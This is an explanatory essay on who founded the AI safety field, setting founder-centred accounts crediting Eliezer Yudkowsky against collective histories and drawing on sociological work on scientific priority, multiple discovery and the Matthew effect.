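# Who Created the AI Safety Field? Founder-Centered and Collective Accounts

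## What is being credited, and what it means to found a field

AI safety is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. Since 2000 it has grown from a handful of writers and philosophers into a profession with its own institutes, funders and government bodies, and people who write about it disagree over who created it. In a September 2025 profile (also published in DT Next as *DoomsdAI*), Kevin Roose of the New York Times called it a field that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher and writer, "more or less invented." *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) traces the field from the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950 to hundreds of researchers, with Yudkowsky entering partway through, alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

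The two statements conflict less than they seem to. They credit different acts, and they may not even describe the same field.

### The field and its boundaries

AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most accounts of the field's origins mention two movements, the rationalist community and effective altruism. The rationalist community grew from 2006 on around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, where Yudkowsky wrote at length about reasoning and AI. Effective altruism tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and it has supplied a large share of AI safety's funding and staff.

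Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They say many researchers would accept this definition but speak and act as if the field were about catastrophic risks from future systems. If they are right, work on biased algorithms and privacy is also AI safety, and the people who started that work have as strong a claim to be founders as anyone who worried about superintelligence.

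The origins of AI safety depend on how broadly the field is defined. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety and AI ethics together to technology ethics, the social study of science and safety engineering, which developed around industrial accidents. It traces the early focus on alignment to a much more recent source, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk. The claim that Yudkowsky invented the field is only plausible for this narrower subject, which Burden and colleagues call "AI existential safety". The term "AI safety" now covers much more, so starting the narrower field would not amount to starting the whole of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international agenda from July 2026, has headings for system evaluation, downstream impact assessment and verification as well as loss-of-control risk.

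### A short chronology

Most of the dates before 2016 come from Burden and colleagues.

- 1950: Turing publishes "Computing Machinery and Intelligence".
- 1960: The mathematician Norbert Wiener warns of the "dominance of the machine", in an essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*.
- 1965: The statistician I. J. Good predicts an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines.
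- 1993: The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularizes the term "singularity" and raises the possibility of human extinction.
- 2000: Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute, which later becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2006: Overcoming Bias goes online; LessWrong follows in 2009.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*.
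- 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sets out a technical agenda, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founds a center for the subject at Berkeley.
- 2023: The British government hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 2026: Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues publish the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with an advisory panel whose members include nominees of 29 nations.

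Who counts as the field's founder depends partly on where a historian starts such a list. Yudkowsky comes first if it starts in 2000, but if it starts in 1960 he inherits a worry that is already forty years old. Burden and colleagues treat 2000 as a break because most earlier thinking was speculation, and only in the 2000s did writers begin to use decision theory, gather in online communities and set up research centers. On their account, however, the Singularity Institute began with the mission of building safe advanced AI itself, and only later turned to the safety problems such systems would pose. They could not establish when that change happened, so even the institute's founding date does not give a firm date for the start of the field.

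### Seven meanings of "founding"

The entries above record quite different contributions, including a passage in a paper, a popular book, a staffed office, and a summit of governments. A person can be called a founder for at least seven reasons.

1. Stating the idea. Wiener and Good both wrote, decades before anyone made a living from the subject, that machines might slip out of human control.
2. Naming it. Yudkowsky's early name was "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI that reliably benefits humanity, and the study of how to build it. Naming on its own may earn little. Auguste Comte invented the word "sociology", yet Hachette Learning's *Were the founders of sociology sociologists?* lists him as a precursor and gives the usual founders as Karl Marx, Emile Durkheim and Max Weber, only one of whom was a sociologist.
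3. Arguing for it persuasively, so that people who had met the idea and shrugged now take it up. *Superintelligence* drew praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed.
4. Setting up an institution. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell each did this, at intervals of five years and then eleven.
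5. Paying for it. Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the Singularity Institute at its start. The largest sums came much later. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups "navigating transformative AI". Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's own main funder.
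6. Recruiting people. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent researchers say that Yudkowsky's writings, including a very long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, helped form their decision to join.
7. Making it respectable. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe". The people with the best claim to have changed that are mostly professors.

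These claims need different kinds of evidence. Dated documents can show who stated or named an idea first, and incorporation papers and grant records can show who set up an institute and who paid for it. Persuasion, recruitment and respectability consist of other people's responses, so the evidence for them is mostly testimony. This testimony is lopsided because researchers who joined after reading Yudkowsky can be asked about it, but histories of AI safety seldom include readers who were put off by him and went into other work.

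Experimental psychology is an example of a field with two founders, Gustav Fechner and Wilhelm Wundt, who both taught at Leipzig. In 1860 Fechner published a book arguing that scientists could measure sensation, and for this Boring (1961), in *Fechner*, credits him with founding psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Fechner wanted to refute materialism, not to found a field. He also did not invent most of the techniques that later psychologists credited to him. Of the three standard methods, Boring dates one to 1700 and finds another in use by a different researcher in 1852, and Fechner shared the third with his brother-in-law. Fechner contributed the case for measurement and a systematic handbook.

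Wundt's claim rests on his institute, which was running by 1879. Robinson (2010), in *Founding fathers*, calls it the first graduate program in psychology anywhere. Partisans of William James later objected that James had a laboratory earlier. *Do Half of America's Psychologists Descend from WUNDT?* endorses the reply that people celebrate Wundt for helping to spread psychology through the world, rather than for having had "some equipment sitting in a room". Whether Fechner or Wundt is the founder therefore depends on whether founding means making the case or building an institution and filling it with students. Wundt himself, in memoirs that Robinson quotes, preferred to call an older Leipzig colleague, the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber, the father of experimental psychology, because Weber was the first to think of measuring the mind.

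On a more radical view, nobody founds a field of thought. Baehr (2002), in *Founders, classics, canons*, argues on logical and historical grounds that a person cannot found a discourse or tradition, and that the word "founder" explains very little. A tradition exists only once other people carry it on, and the supposed founder does not control whether they will. Léon, in *Questioning the idea of 'founding text'*, similarly argues that a text becomes "founding" only in retrospect. Her example is a 1952 work on discourse analysis by the American linguist Zellig Harris, which French linguists adopted as their founding text in the late 1960s, in two different versions. Good's 1965 paper looks like a similar case. Histories of AI safety now quote it near the beginning, but the first institute in the chronology opened 35 years after the paper appeared.

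Baehr's objection works well against loose talk of inventing a field, but it has less force against claims about organizations and money, because an institute has an opening date and a list of people who signed the papers. *Founders, classics and the concept of a canon* (Baehr and O'Brien, 1994) covers founders of discourse and founders of institutions in separate chapters, a useful distinction here. The claim that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute describes an event in 2000, whereas the claim that he founded AI safety is partly a judgment about what thousands of other people did afterwards, and why.

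### Founder-centered and collective accounts

A founder-centered account explains the field chiefly by what one person or a few people did. For example, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that AI safety "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky" and that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned their concerns into a technical agenda. A collective account explains the field by networks, institutions and parallel work. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trace the origins of three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself) and then the channels that spread them: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

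Both kinds of account name people, and many histories mix the two. Transformer begins by saying that alignment "grew from work by Eliezer Yudkowsky" but within a few paragraphs turns to professors, companies, donors and training programs. The two kinds are easier to tell apart by how much of the explanation would survive if a given name were removed. Without Yudkowsky, the sentence in *Mind the Gap!* would still name Bostrom, so it is founder-centered without making Yudkowsky the sole founder. A history built around forums and prizes would still have those channels without him, though it would need to explain who built the forum.

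Founder-centered histories tend to treat agreement as evidence of influence, but a researcher who shares Yudkowsky's worry may have got it from I. J. Good or come to it independently. Collective histories can describe a network in detail without explaining why it formed around this worry when most academics thought it eccentric.

### Why people argue about it

The dispute over who founded AI safety is partly about who has authority over the field's direction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's boundaries affect whom the public and politicians treat as experts. An origin story is one way to draw those boundaries. Starting the history with existential risk can make researchers on bias look like latecomers, while starting it with safety engineering can make the people worried about superintelligence look like one branch among several.

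Opponents also find founders useful. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, complained that their critics in AI safety have no standard argument for them to answer. They wrote that the community does have "a central figure: Eliezer Yudkowsky", so they turned to the book he had just published with his colleague Nate Soares. This is a reasonable way to pick a target, but even if all their objections succeeded, it is unclear how much of the field they would have answered, since a researcher who accepts neither Yudkowsky's premises nor his near-certainty of doom may have other grounds for concern.

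Credit for founding the field also affects who is blamed for the AI race, the competition among companies to build ever more powerful systems. DT Next reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the man who became their first major investor. Yudkowsky wants all such companies shut down. Still, someone who gives him most of the credit for the field will find it hard to clear him of all responsibility for companies that grew up close to it. The same standard of proof should apply to credit and blame, so a critic who uses Altman's remark to blame Yudkowsky cannot dismiss it as flattery when an admirer uses it to show his influence.

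Origins also bear on public trust. *Whose Safety?* (2026) asserts that the AI safety community has "deep ties to eugenics". It relies on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argued in 2024 that the movement's intellectual roots lie in a set of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, Rationalism and effective altruism, and connected them to a second wave of the eugenics tradition. Such a history can give people a reason to ask whom the field is meant to protect, though it cannot show that a warning about AI is false. That question matters more if a few thinkers from one milieu made the field than if engineers, sociologists and ethicists did much of the work.

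Transformer attributes distrust to a different source, the community's practice of training, funding and publishing its own researchers outside the universities. Working this way is fast, but it gave up the legitimacy that academic science inherits. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' wariness of the community to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

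## How credit for discoveries is assigned in science

Since the 1950s, sociologists have studied how scientists divide credit, mostly in physics, chemistry and biology. Their work helps explain why a few people get most of the credit for a field like AI safety. It also offers a rough way to estimate whether an idea would have appeared without the person credited with it.

### Why scientists fight over priority

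Priority means having been the first to state an idea or publish a result. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton made disputes over it a research subject in a 1957 address. He observed that scientists had fought about priority for three centuries, that many of them were otherwise modest, and that friends and countrymen with nothing to gain often joined in, so vanity could not be the whole explanation. He argued that scientists prize originality above almost everything else, but once they publish a finding anybody may use it, and they keep only the recognition. In the most notorious dispute, with Leibniz over the calculus, Newton used his position as president of the Royal Society to pick the committee that judged the matter, and he wrote much of its report.

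One person often gets the recognition even when a rival was only slightly later. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on February 14, 1876, hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. According to Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), the legal fight that followed cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favor in 1879. Bell's lead of a few hours establishes who was first, but it is almost no evidence of who contributed more to the telephone.

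### Multiple discovery

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people independently reach the same idea. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such inventions and discoveries, including the calculus, oxygen, natural selection and sunspots (four observers in 1611). They took the list as evidence that an invention becomes close to inevitable once a culture has the parts for it, as the steamboat did once there were boats and steam engines. Ogburn admitted that the wheel was harder to explain this way, since it very probably had only one origin.

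In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) pointed out that the thesis that scientists often make the same discovery independently had itself been rediscovered repeatedly for centuries. His partial list of the people who rediscovered it includes Macaulay, Engels and Einstein.

Merton had already gone further in 1961, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples, even those with a single known discoverer. In the summary by the historian of science Brooke, such "singletons" are forestalled multiples, meaning that other people were on their way to the same result and stopped when the first discoverer published. Part of Merton's evidence was that scientists hurry into print because they believe somebody else is close. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how many rivals they have. The thesis is also hard to test, because it treats every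 lone discovery as a multiple that was cut short, so no lone discovery can be evidence against it.

Historians also have to decide when two discoveries count as the same. Ogburn and Thomas grouped Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity with that of three botanists in 1900. They also paired Kant's hypothesis about the origin of the solar system with Laplace's, which came 41 years later, though they conceded that Laplace had worked his out in more scientific detail. The more loosely a historian describes an idea, the more people can be credited with it. Many people have thought that machines might become dangerous, but far fewer have made a precise argument about why they would.

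### A model of independent discovery

Chance alone would lead scientists to make many of the same discoveries independently, so a list of such cases does not by itself show that discoveries are inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in 1963 by imagining a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some men grab the same apple, and some apples stay on the tree. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later developed the idea into a theory of scientific creativity.

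Suppose that people find an idea on average m times in some period, and that each find is independent of the others. The number of finders then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events. The chance of exactly k finders is

P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). With m = 1, the chance that nobody finds the idea is e^(−1), or 37%. The chance of exactly one finder is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. Only 63% of ideas ever come to light, so multiples make up 26/63, or 42%, of the ideas that anybody finds. A world with m = 1 would therefore supply plenty of entries for a list like Ogburn and Thomas's while missing more than a third of the ideas within its reach.

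Nobody can count the ideas that everyone missed, but m can be estimated from the multiples alone. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triple to double discoveries is m/3, and the ratio of quadruple to triple discoveries is m/4. Merton had collected 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. The first ratio therefore gives an m of about 0.9, and the second about 1.3. Price thought m = 1 was a good fit, since it would give 184 doubles, 61 triples and 15 quadruples for every thousand ideas. The higher estimate from the larger groups suggests that m varies between ideas, with a few attracting far more searchers than the rest.

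The same model gives an answer to the counterfactual question. Take a person who found the idea, and let s be that person's share of the total rate of discovery. Without this person, the others would still find the idea (1 − s)m times on average. The chance that none of them finds it is e^(−(1−s)m), so the chance that at least one does is

1 − e^(−(1−s)m)

The model treats discoveries as independent, so this holds even though we know that the person succeeded. For someone with 30% of the discovery rate (s = 0.3), the chance that others would also have found the idea is 50% at m = 1 and 88% at m = 3.

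| Person's share of the discovery rate (s) | m = 0.2 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 59% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 39% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 10% | 26% |

A person can be hard to replace for two different reasons. They may do most of the searching for an idea, so that s is close to 1, or they may be one of very few people who care about it at all, so that m is small. In the left-hand column, even a person with a tenth of the discovery rate is hard to replace, because the remaining nine tenths of that rate is so small.

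The model also gives the median wait for somebody else to find the idea. With a 20-year period and s = 0.3, that wait is about 20 years at m = 1 and under 7 years at m = 3. A person can therefore bring an idea forward by years even if others would eventually have found it, which matters a lot if the idea is a warning.

These numbers rest on strong assumptions. The model assumes that researchers work independently, but real researchers read the same journals and learn from the same teachers, and Merton himself stressed that scientists who are far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. Their discoveries should therefore cluster more than the model allows. The model also assumes a fixed period during which everyone keeps searching at a steady rate. In practice, once the first finder publishes a result, others who learn of it can no longer discover it independently, and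 most of those who were looking stop. The historical record will then contain fewer multiples than the model predicts, even for ideas that a dozen people would have reached within a few years, so a single recorded discoverer is weak evidence that the person was irreplaceable.

Nobody can measure m or s for any single idea in history, but the formula still helps make a vague claim more exact. Someone who says that an idea would never have appeared without a certain person is claiming that (1 − s)m is close to zero, and should say whether that is because the person did nearly all the searching or because hardly anyone searched. Evidence that other people stated the idea before they could have heard of it counts against both explanations.

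### How often researchers duplicate one another

Lists of famous examples, such as Ogburn and Thomas's, cannot show how common multiple discovery is. Clancy makes this objection in *How common is independent discovery?* and collects studies that start from something closer to a full population of ideas.

Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966 about whether others had beaten them to a result. Of those who answered, 63% said this had happened at least once in their careers. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project, from which Clancy infers a rate of about 2.5% per project. Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein model in a shared data bank before they publish, so duplicate work is recorded even if one team comes second. From 1999 to 2017, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Patents give a much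 lower figure. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office issued 1,329 decisions on rival claims to the same invention, equal to roughly 0.02% of successful applications.

These rates are far below the 42% that the Poisson model gives for m = 1, but the surveys and data banks count only duplicates that arise in the short interval before somebody publishes, while the model assumes that everyone keeps searching. To estimate what would happen if others kept searching, Clancy assumes that a rival's chance of publishing the same idea stays at 2 to 3% every year. On that assumption, if the original discoverer drops the project behind an ordinary paper, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody else publishes the idea in the next 20 years.

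Important ideas probably attract more rivals. Hill and Stein found that proteins with the features that attract citations also attract many more research teams, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If the yearly chance of a rival publishing is 10% instead of 2 to 3%, the chance that an idea stays missing for 20 years falls to 12%, which matches the 88% chance of rediscovery in the table for m = 3 and s = 0.3. But Clancy chose the 10% as an illustration and did not measure it.

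Clancy thinks the fragile ideas are those whose importance is clear only in hindsight, because few people look for them beforehand. This seriously qualifies Merton's thesis, and a worry about AI that most academics dismissed as fringe may well be one of them.

Wars come closest to an experiment in which one set of scientists cannot read what another has published. Clancy describes work by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War, when the share of citations going to enemy scientists' papers fell by 85%. The topics of the two camps' papers, as judged by their titles, drifted further apart each year until the war ended. They should have stayed similar if most discoveries were ready to be made by whoever was working in the field. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely touched. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck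 on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet researchers had worked on such problems extensively. Neither episode is a clean test, since some papers always got through and governments steered research on both sides, but they suggest that isolated communities develop different sciences, even if both eventually reach the main results.

### Who gets the credit when several people have a claim

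Credit for a discovery is supposed to go to whoever made it first, but reputation also affects who gets it. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists receive too much credit and unknown ones too little. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who already have will be given more. It appears mainly when scientists of unequal rank write a paper together or make the same discovery separately. One physicist had resented the effect when he was unknown, and by the time of his interview suspected that he was getting credit for things "other people figured out". Merton thought this testimony persuasive because it came from people who had benefited from the effect.

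Readers have a practical reason to behave this way, since no scientist can read everything and a familiar name helps them choose what to read. Merton cites a finding that psychologists chose 15 to 23% of articles based on who had written them. He also describes a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that reached a British committee with his name missing. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, but found merit in it after learning who had written it.

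In 1993 the historian Margaret Rossiter gave the name "Matilda effect" to the habit of crediting women's scientific work to men or forgetting it altogether. She named it after Matilda Joslyn Gage, an American suffragist who had written about the neglect of women inventors in the nineteenth century. One of Rossiter's cases is the physicist Lise Meitner, who helped to discover and explain nuclear fission but had no share in the Nobel Prize that her collaborator Otto Hahn received for it. Merton's own paper is another example. He later wrote that he had relied so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been a joint author. Rossiter's historical cases show that this happens but not how often. They are still a good reason to ask who else contributed when a history names one man.

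The names given to discoveries are an even less reliable guide to who made them. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed a law, which he fittingly credited to Merton: "No scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer." The bell curve, for instance, is also called the Gaussian, after Carl Friedrich Gauss, although Abraham de Moivre had published a version of it in 1733, before Gauss was born. Stigler attributed this pattern to how names are chosen rather than to theft or carelessness. Working scientists choose them to honor a person's general standing, usually far in time or place from the discovery, and few of these scientists have studied the history. If "founder" works in a similar way, the title is decent evidence of whom a community admires but doesn't reliably show who did what first.

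### Measuring the effect of fame

Testimony from laureates cannot establish how strong the Matthew effect is, because famous scientists may simply do better work. To separate the effect of status from that of quality, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a coveted appointment in American biomedicine. They paired articles these scientists had published before the appointment with very similar articles by close contenders who were not appointed, matching citation trends as well. The appointment could not have improved a paper already in print, so if the appointed scientist's paper then gained citations relative to its match, the likely cause was the author's new status.

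The winners' papers did gain, but only slightly and briefly. When Azoulay and colleagues adjusted only for the quality of the scientist, not the article, the apparent effect was much larger. This is a reason for caution about older studies, and about treating a scientist's fame as evidence that it is undeserved.

The gain was larger in novel areas of science, in work that combined several fields, and in less prominent journals, where readers had trouble judging quality. It was also larger for winners who had been less well known. A new field meets most of these conditions, so reputation may distort credit more there than in mature biomedicine. However, the study measured citations by specialists, whereas the label "founder" often comes from journalists and critics, who can apply it without reading the papers.

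A second test concerns how eminent scientists affect the researchers around them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined subfields of the life sciences after a leading figure died prematurely. The working-paper version covers 452 such scientists. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published far fewer articles in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more on average. The additional articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many came from people new to the subfield, who drew on a different body of earlier work.

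This result undermines the counterfactual formula's assumption that everyone else would keep searching at the same rate if one person were removed. In these subfields, collaborators had depended on the star, and outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership. A fair estimate of a dominant figure's contribution would have to subtract the work that their presence prevented, which is nearly impossible to observe while they are alive. The deaths also occurred in subfields that already existed, so they cannot show what would have happened if the star had never entered science and somebody else had needed to start the subfield.

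### From discoveries to fields

None of these theories fully applies to founding a field, which is not a discovery. Two chemists can isolate the same gas because it exists before either of them finds it. But a field consists of particular people, jobs, journals and habits of argument, so a second founder starting separately would have produced a different one, much as Soviet and American mathematics diverged. Founding a field also takes years of recruiting, which one person cannot complete alone as they could a proof.

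In 2005, the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross offered a theory better suited to this question. It concerns what they call scientific and intellectual movements, which are collective efforts to pursue a line of research despite resistance from other scholars. They argue that such a movement is more likely to emerge when people of high standing have a complaint against the prevailing view. Its success then depends on jobs, money and prestige, on places where members can spend time with potential recruits, and on someone presenting the ideas in terms the wider profession cares about. In this theory, a founder is someone who supplied some of these things. The emphasis on high-status rebels fits poorly with the story of a self-taught outsider starting a field like AI safety, but Frickel and Gross were describing tendencies, so one exception would not refute them.

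The older work on discovery is still useful for the parts of founding that resemble discovery, such as stating an idea. The counterfactual formula applies to stating an idea about as well as it does to discoveries in chemistry, but it fits setting up an institution less well. Nobody else would have opened the same institute, but it is better to compare it with any institute that could have done the same job, and on that comparison the founder's share may be well below 1.

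Someone who brings scattered ideas together is harder to replace than someone who has any one of them. Merton observed that other people had hit upon much of what Sigmund Freud taught, but Freud made psychologists pay attention to it as a whole. Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently, and it took 30 other men to match his contribution to them. The Poisson model shows why such people matter even when each of their ideas is replaceable. If a field needs five ideas, and each has an independent 88% chance of turning up without the founder, all five turn up only 53% of the time. If each chance is 50%, all five turn up 3% of the time. One idea often suggests the next, which would raise these odds, but five people with one idea each would still need somebody to notice that they were working on the same subject.

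Early advantages then compound. Merton noted that successful research centers attract more money and better students, which makes them more successful still. At the time, six American universities awarded 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but had trained 69% of the PhDs who went on to win Nobel Prizes. In a young field with one or two institutes, a small head start could determine where students go and which problems they regard as central. The first person in the field may therefore deserve a good deal of credit for its character, even if they deserve little for its existence.

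## The case for Eliezer Yudkowsky as sole founder

The bluntest version of the claim comes from the Institute of Art and Ideas, an events organizer. Its speaker biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, begins "Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the field of AI Safety" and gives no evidence. Roose's "more or less invented" is an aside in a long newspaper profile that describes Yudkowsky's career in detail but does not compare him with other possible founders.

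Yudkowsky made a similar claim himself in a 2023 TED talk, saying that he "more or less founded the field two decades ago", when nobody else thought it rewarding enough to work on (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). He was talking about a narrower field than the institute or Roose, since his previous sentence was about aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a human brain can. He also claimed to have been the first to work on the problem, which is different from having been the first to think of it.

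Other descriptions stop short of calling him the only founder. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an entry in the magazine's list of influential people in AI, calls him "one of the founders of the field of AI alignment". MIRI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a biography from his own institute, calls him "a founding researcher" of that field, and *Eliezer Yudkowsky* from his publisher, Hachette Book Group, uses nearly the same phrase. In *The end is nigh*, written for the Spectator, Alton said only that he was one of the first to take superintelligent AI seriously. MIRI has every reason to promote him, so its choice not to call him the sole founder is some evidence against that claim.

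These quotations probably reflect fewer independent judgments than they seem to. Biographies like these often come from the subject or the publisher, which would explain why MIRI's and Hachette's match. An author note at TIME calls Yudkowsky "widely regarded as a founder of the field" and dates his work on alignment from 2001, as he did in the TED talk. Roose's phrase also resembles Yudkowsky's own, though Roose interviewed him several times and may well have arrived at it separately. None of these sources cites a history of the field, so the case has to rest on what Yudkowsky did.

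### From speeding AI up to making it safe

Yudkowsky was 20 when he set up the Singularity Institute. At the time he wanted to hasten the singularity, the point at which AI would surpass human intelligence (Hagey, 2025, *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*). Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met him when he was a teenager, told Roose that Yudkowsky seemed to think nobody else on the planet was smart enough to create AGI.

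Yudkowsky has been harsh about his early thinking on AI. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky, 2017) collects older blog posts that use his intellectual history to illustrate irrational belief, with titles such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". As he tells it, he had assumed that any sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and then do it, so the best thing anyone could do was to build one quickly. He first asked how to give a machine good goals as a precaution, in case that assumption was wrong, and only later decided that it was.

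Burden and colleagues could not establish when the institute changed its aim, but Yudkowsky's own dates narrow it down. In the TED talk he said he had worked on alignment since 2001, about a year after the institute was founded. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates his change of mind to roughly 2000 to 2003, with the last step in 2003. Both dates can be right if he started on the problem before he was convinced that everything depended on it. Either date puts him ahead of Bostrom's institute, though both imply that his own institute did not turn to safety until one to three years after it opened.

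His publications from those years support the earlier date. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is a book-length design for an AI's goals. The AI would treat the goals its programmers gave it as an imperfect guide to what they meant, and would correct those goals as it learned. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that an AI should pursue what people would want under better conditions, for instance if they knew more and had thought for longer. It left open how to build such an AI. Together the texts show that by 2004 he was treating the control of advanced AI as a design problem and working on it year after year, which is most of what the TED claim requires. The claim would be false if anyone had done the same before 2001, but the chronology above lists no one who did. Because the institute published both texts itself, they are not evidence that academics had accepted the subject.

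### The blogs, the Harry Potter novel and the people they recruited

These arguments circulated mainly among futurists on the internet, and Yudkowsky found most of his readers by writing about other subjects. Between 2006 and 2009 he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, where he wrote chiefly about how people reason and fool themselves. He then founded LessWrong, and MIRI later published more than 300 of his posts from the two blogs as an ebook. In 2010 he began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel that ran to more than 600,000 words. In the profile that DT Next republished, Roose wrote that Yudkowsky hoped the novel would introduce more people to the core ideas of Rationalism.

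Roose says he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, "somewhat sheepishly", that the novel inspired their choice of career. This is good evidence of the novel's influence, but not all of that influence helped safety. Some young Rationalists joined MIRI and others took jobs at companies such as OpenAI and Google, so the novel also brought staff to companies that Yudkowsky wants to shut down.

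The best available numbers on recruitment come from a survey that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran between September and November 2020. It invited people it thought likely to do a great deal of good, and about 200 answered. Most were doing or interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the far future and includes AI safety. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, reports how much each of 34 organizations, publications and meeting places had helped them. Seven scored highly on several different measures:

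- 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice;
- the Centre for Effective Altruism;
- local and university effective altruism groups;
- the Future of Humanity Institute;
- Bostrom's works;
- Yudkowsky's works;
- the works of Peter Singer, a moral philosopher.

LessWrong came in a second tier, with OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran some programs jointly with MIRI.

For one of these measures, respondents rated how much each item had helped or hindered them. Rose turned the ratings into points and found that no item got more than 10% of the total. Organizations together received 60 to 70% of the credit and written works 20 to 30%. Answers were even more scattered when an open question asked respondents to name up to four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. About 62% of the 867 answers didn't name a specific person, organization or publication, and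 instead gave things such as supportive families and "the EA community".

Open Philanthropy also asked how respondents had first encountered the ideas of effective altruism and related movements. A friend, relative or other personal contact played some part in 79 of 217 cases (36%), but no one person introduced more than two respondents. Rose sorted the answers in a way that favored authors over friends. For example, if a friend casually recommended the Harry Potter novel and the respondent loved it and went on to LessWrong, Rose attributed the introduction to the novel.

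These figures count against the idea that Yudkowsky recruited the field single-handedly, but they probably understate his part in it. The survey covered longtermist work generally, and his share is likely to be higher within AI safety. It also divided his influence among several items, including his works, LessWrong and MIRI, which together could have exceeded 10%. Above all, Rose thinks most of the effects it recorded happened between 2015 and 2018, when Bostrom's institute was already ten years old. Later surveys of effective altruists suggest LessWrong mattered more to people who joined early. The evidence for the years before 2010, which matter most to a claim about founding, is still mostly testimony.

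One bias in the data favors him. Rose calls it "primarily data about success stories", because people whom the movement drove away were not invited to respond. Even those who stayed gave negative ratings more often to organizations and writings associated with rationalism than to others.

### What Sam Altman said

Altman's remarks are the best-known testimony to Yudkowsky's influence, but both Roose and Alton quote them without their opening sentence. On February 3, 2023, Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". His reasons, given in the same post, were that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI", had helped DeepMind get funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai" (reproduced in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI*, 2023). In a follow-up, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky might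 at some point deserve the Nobel Peace Prize "for this". Altman was therefore praising him for bringing AGI closer, and did not credit him in either post with founding AI safety.

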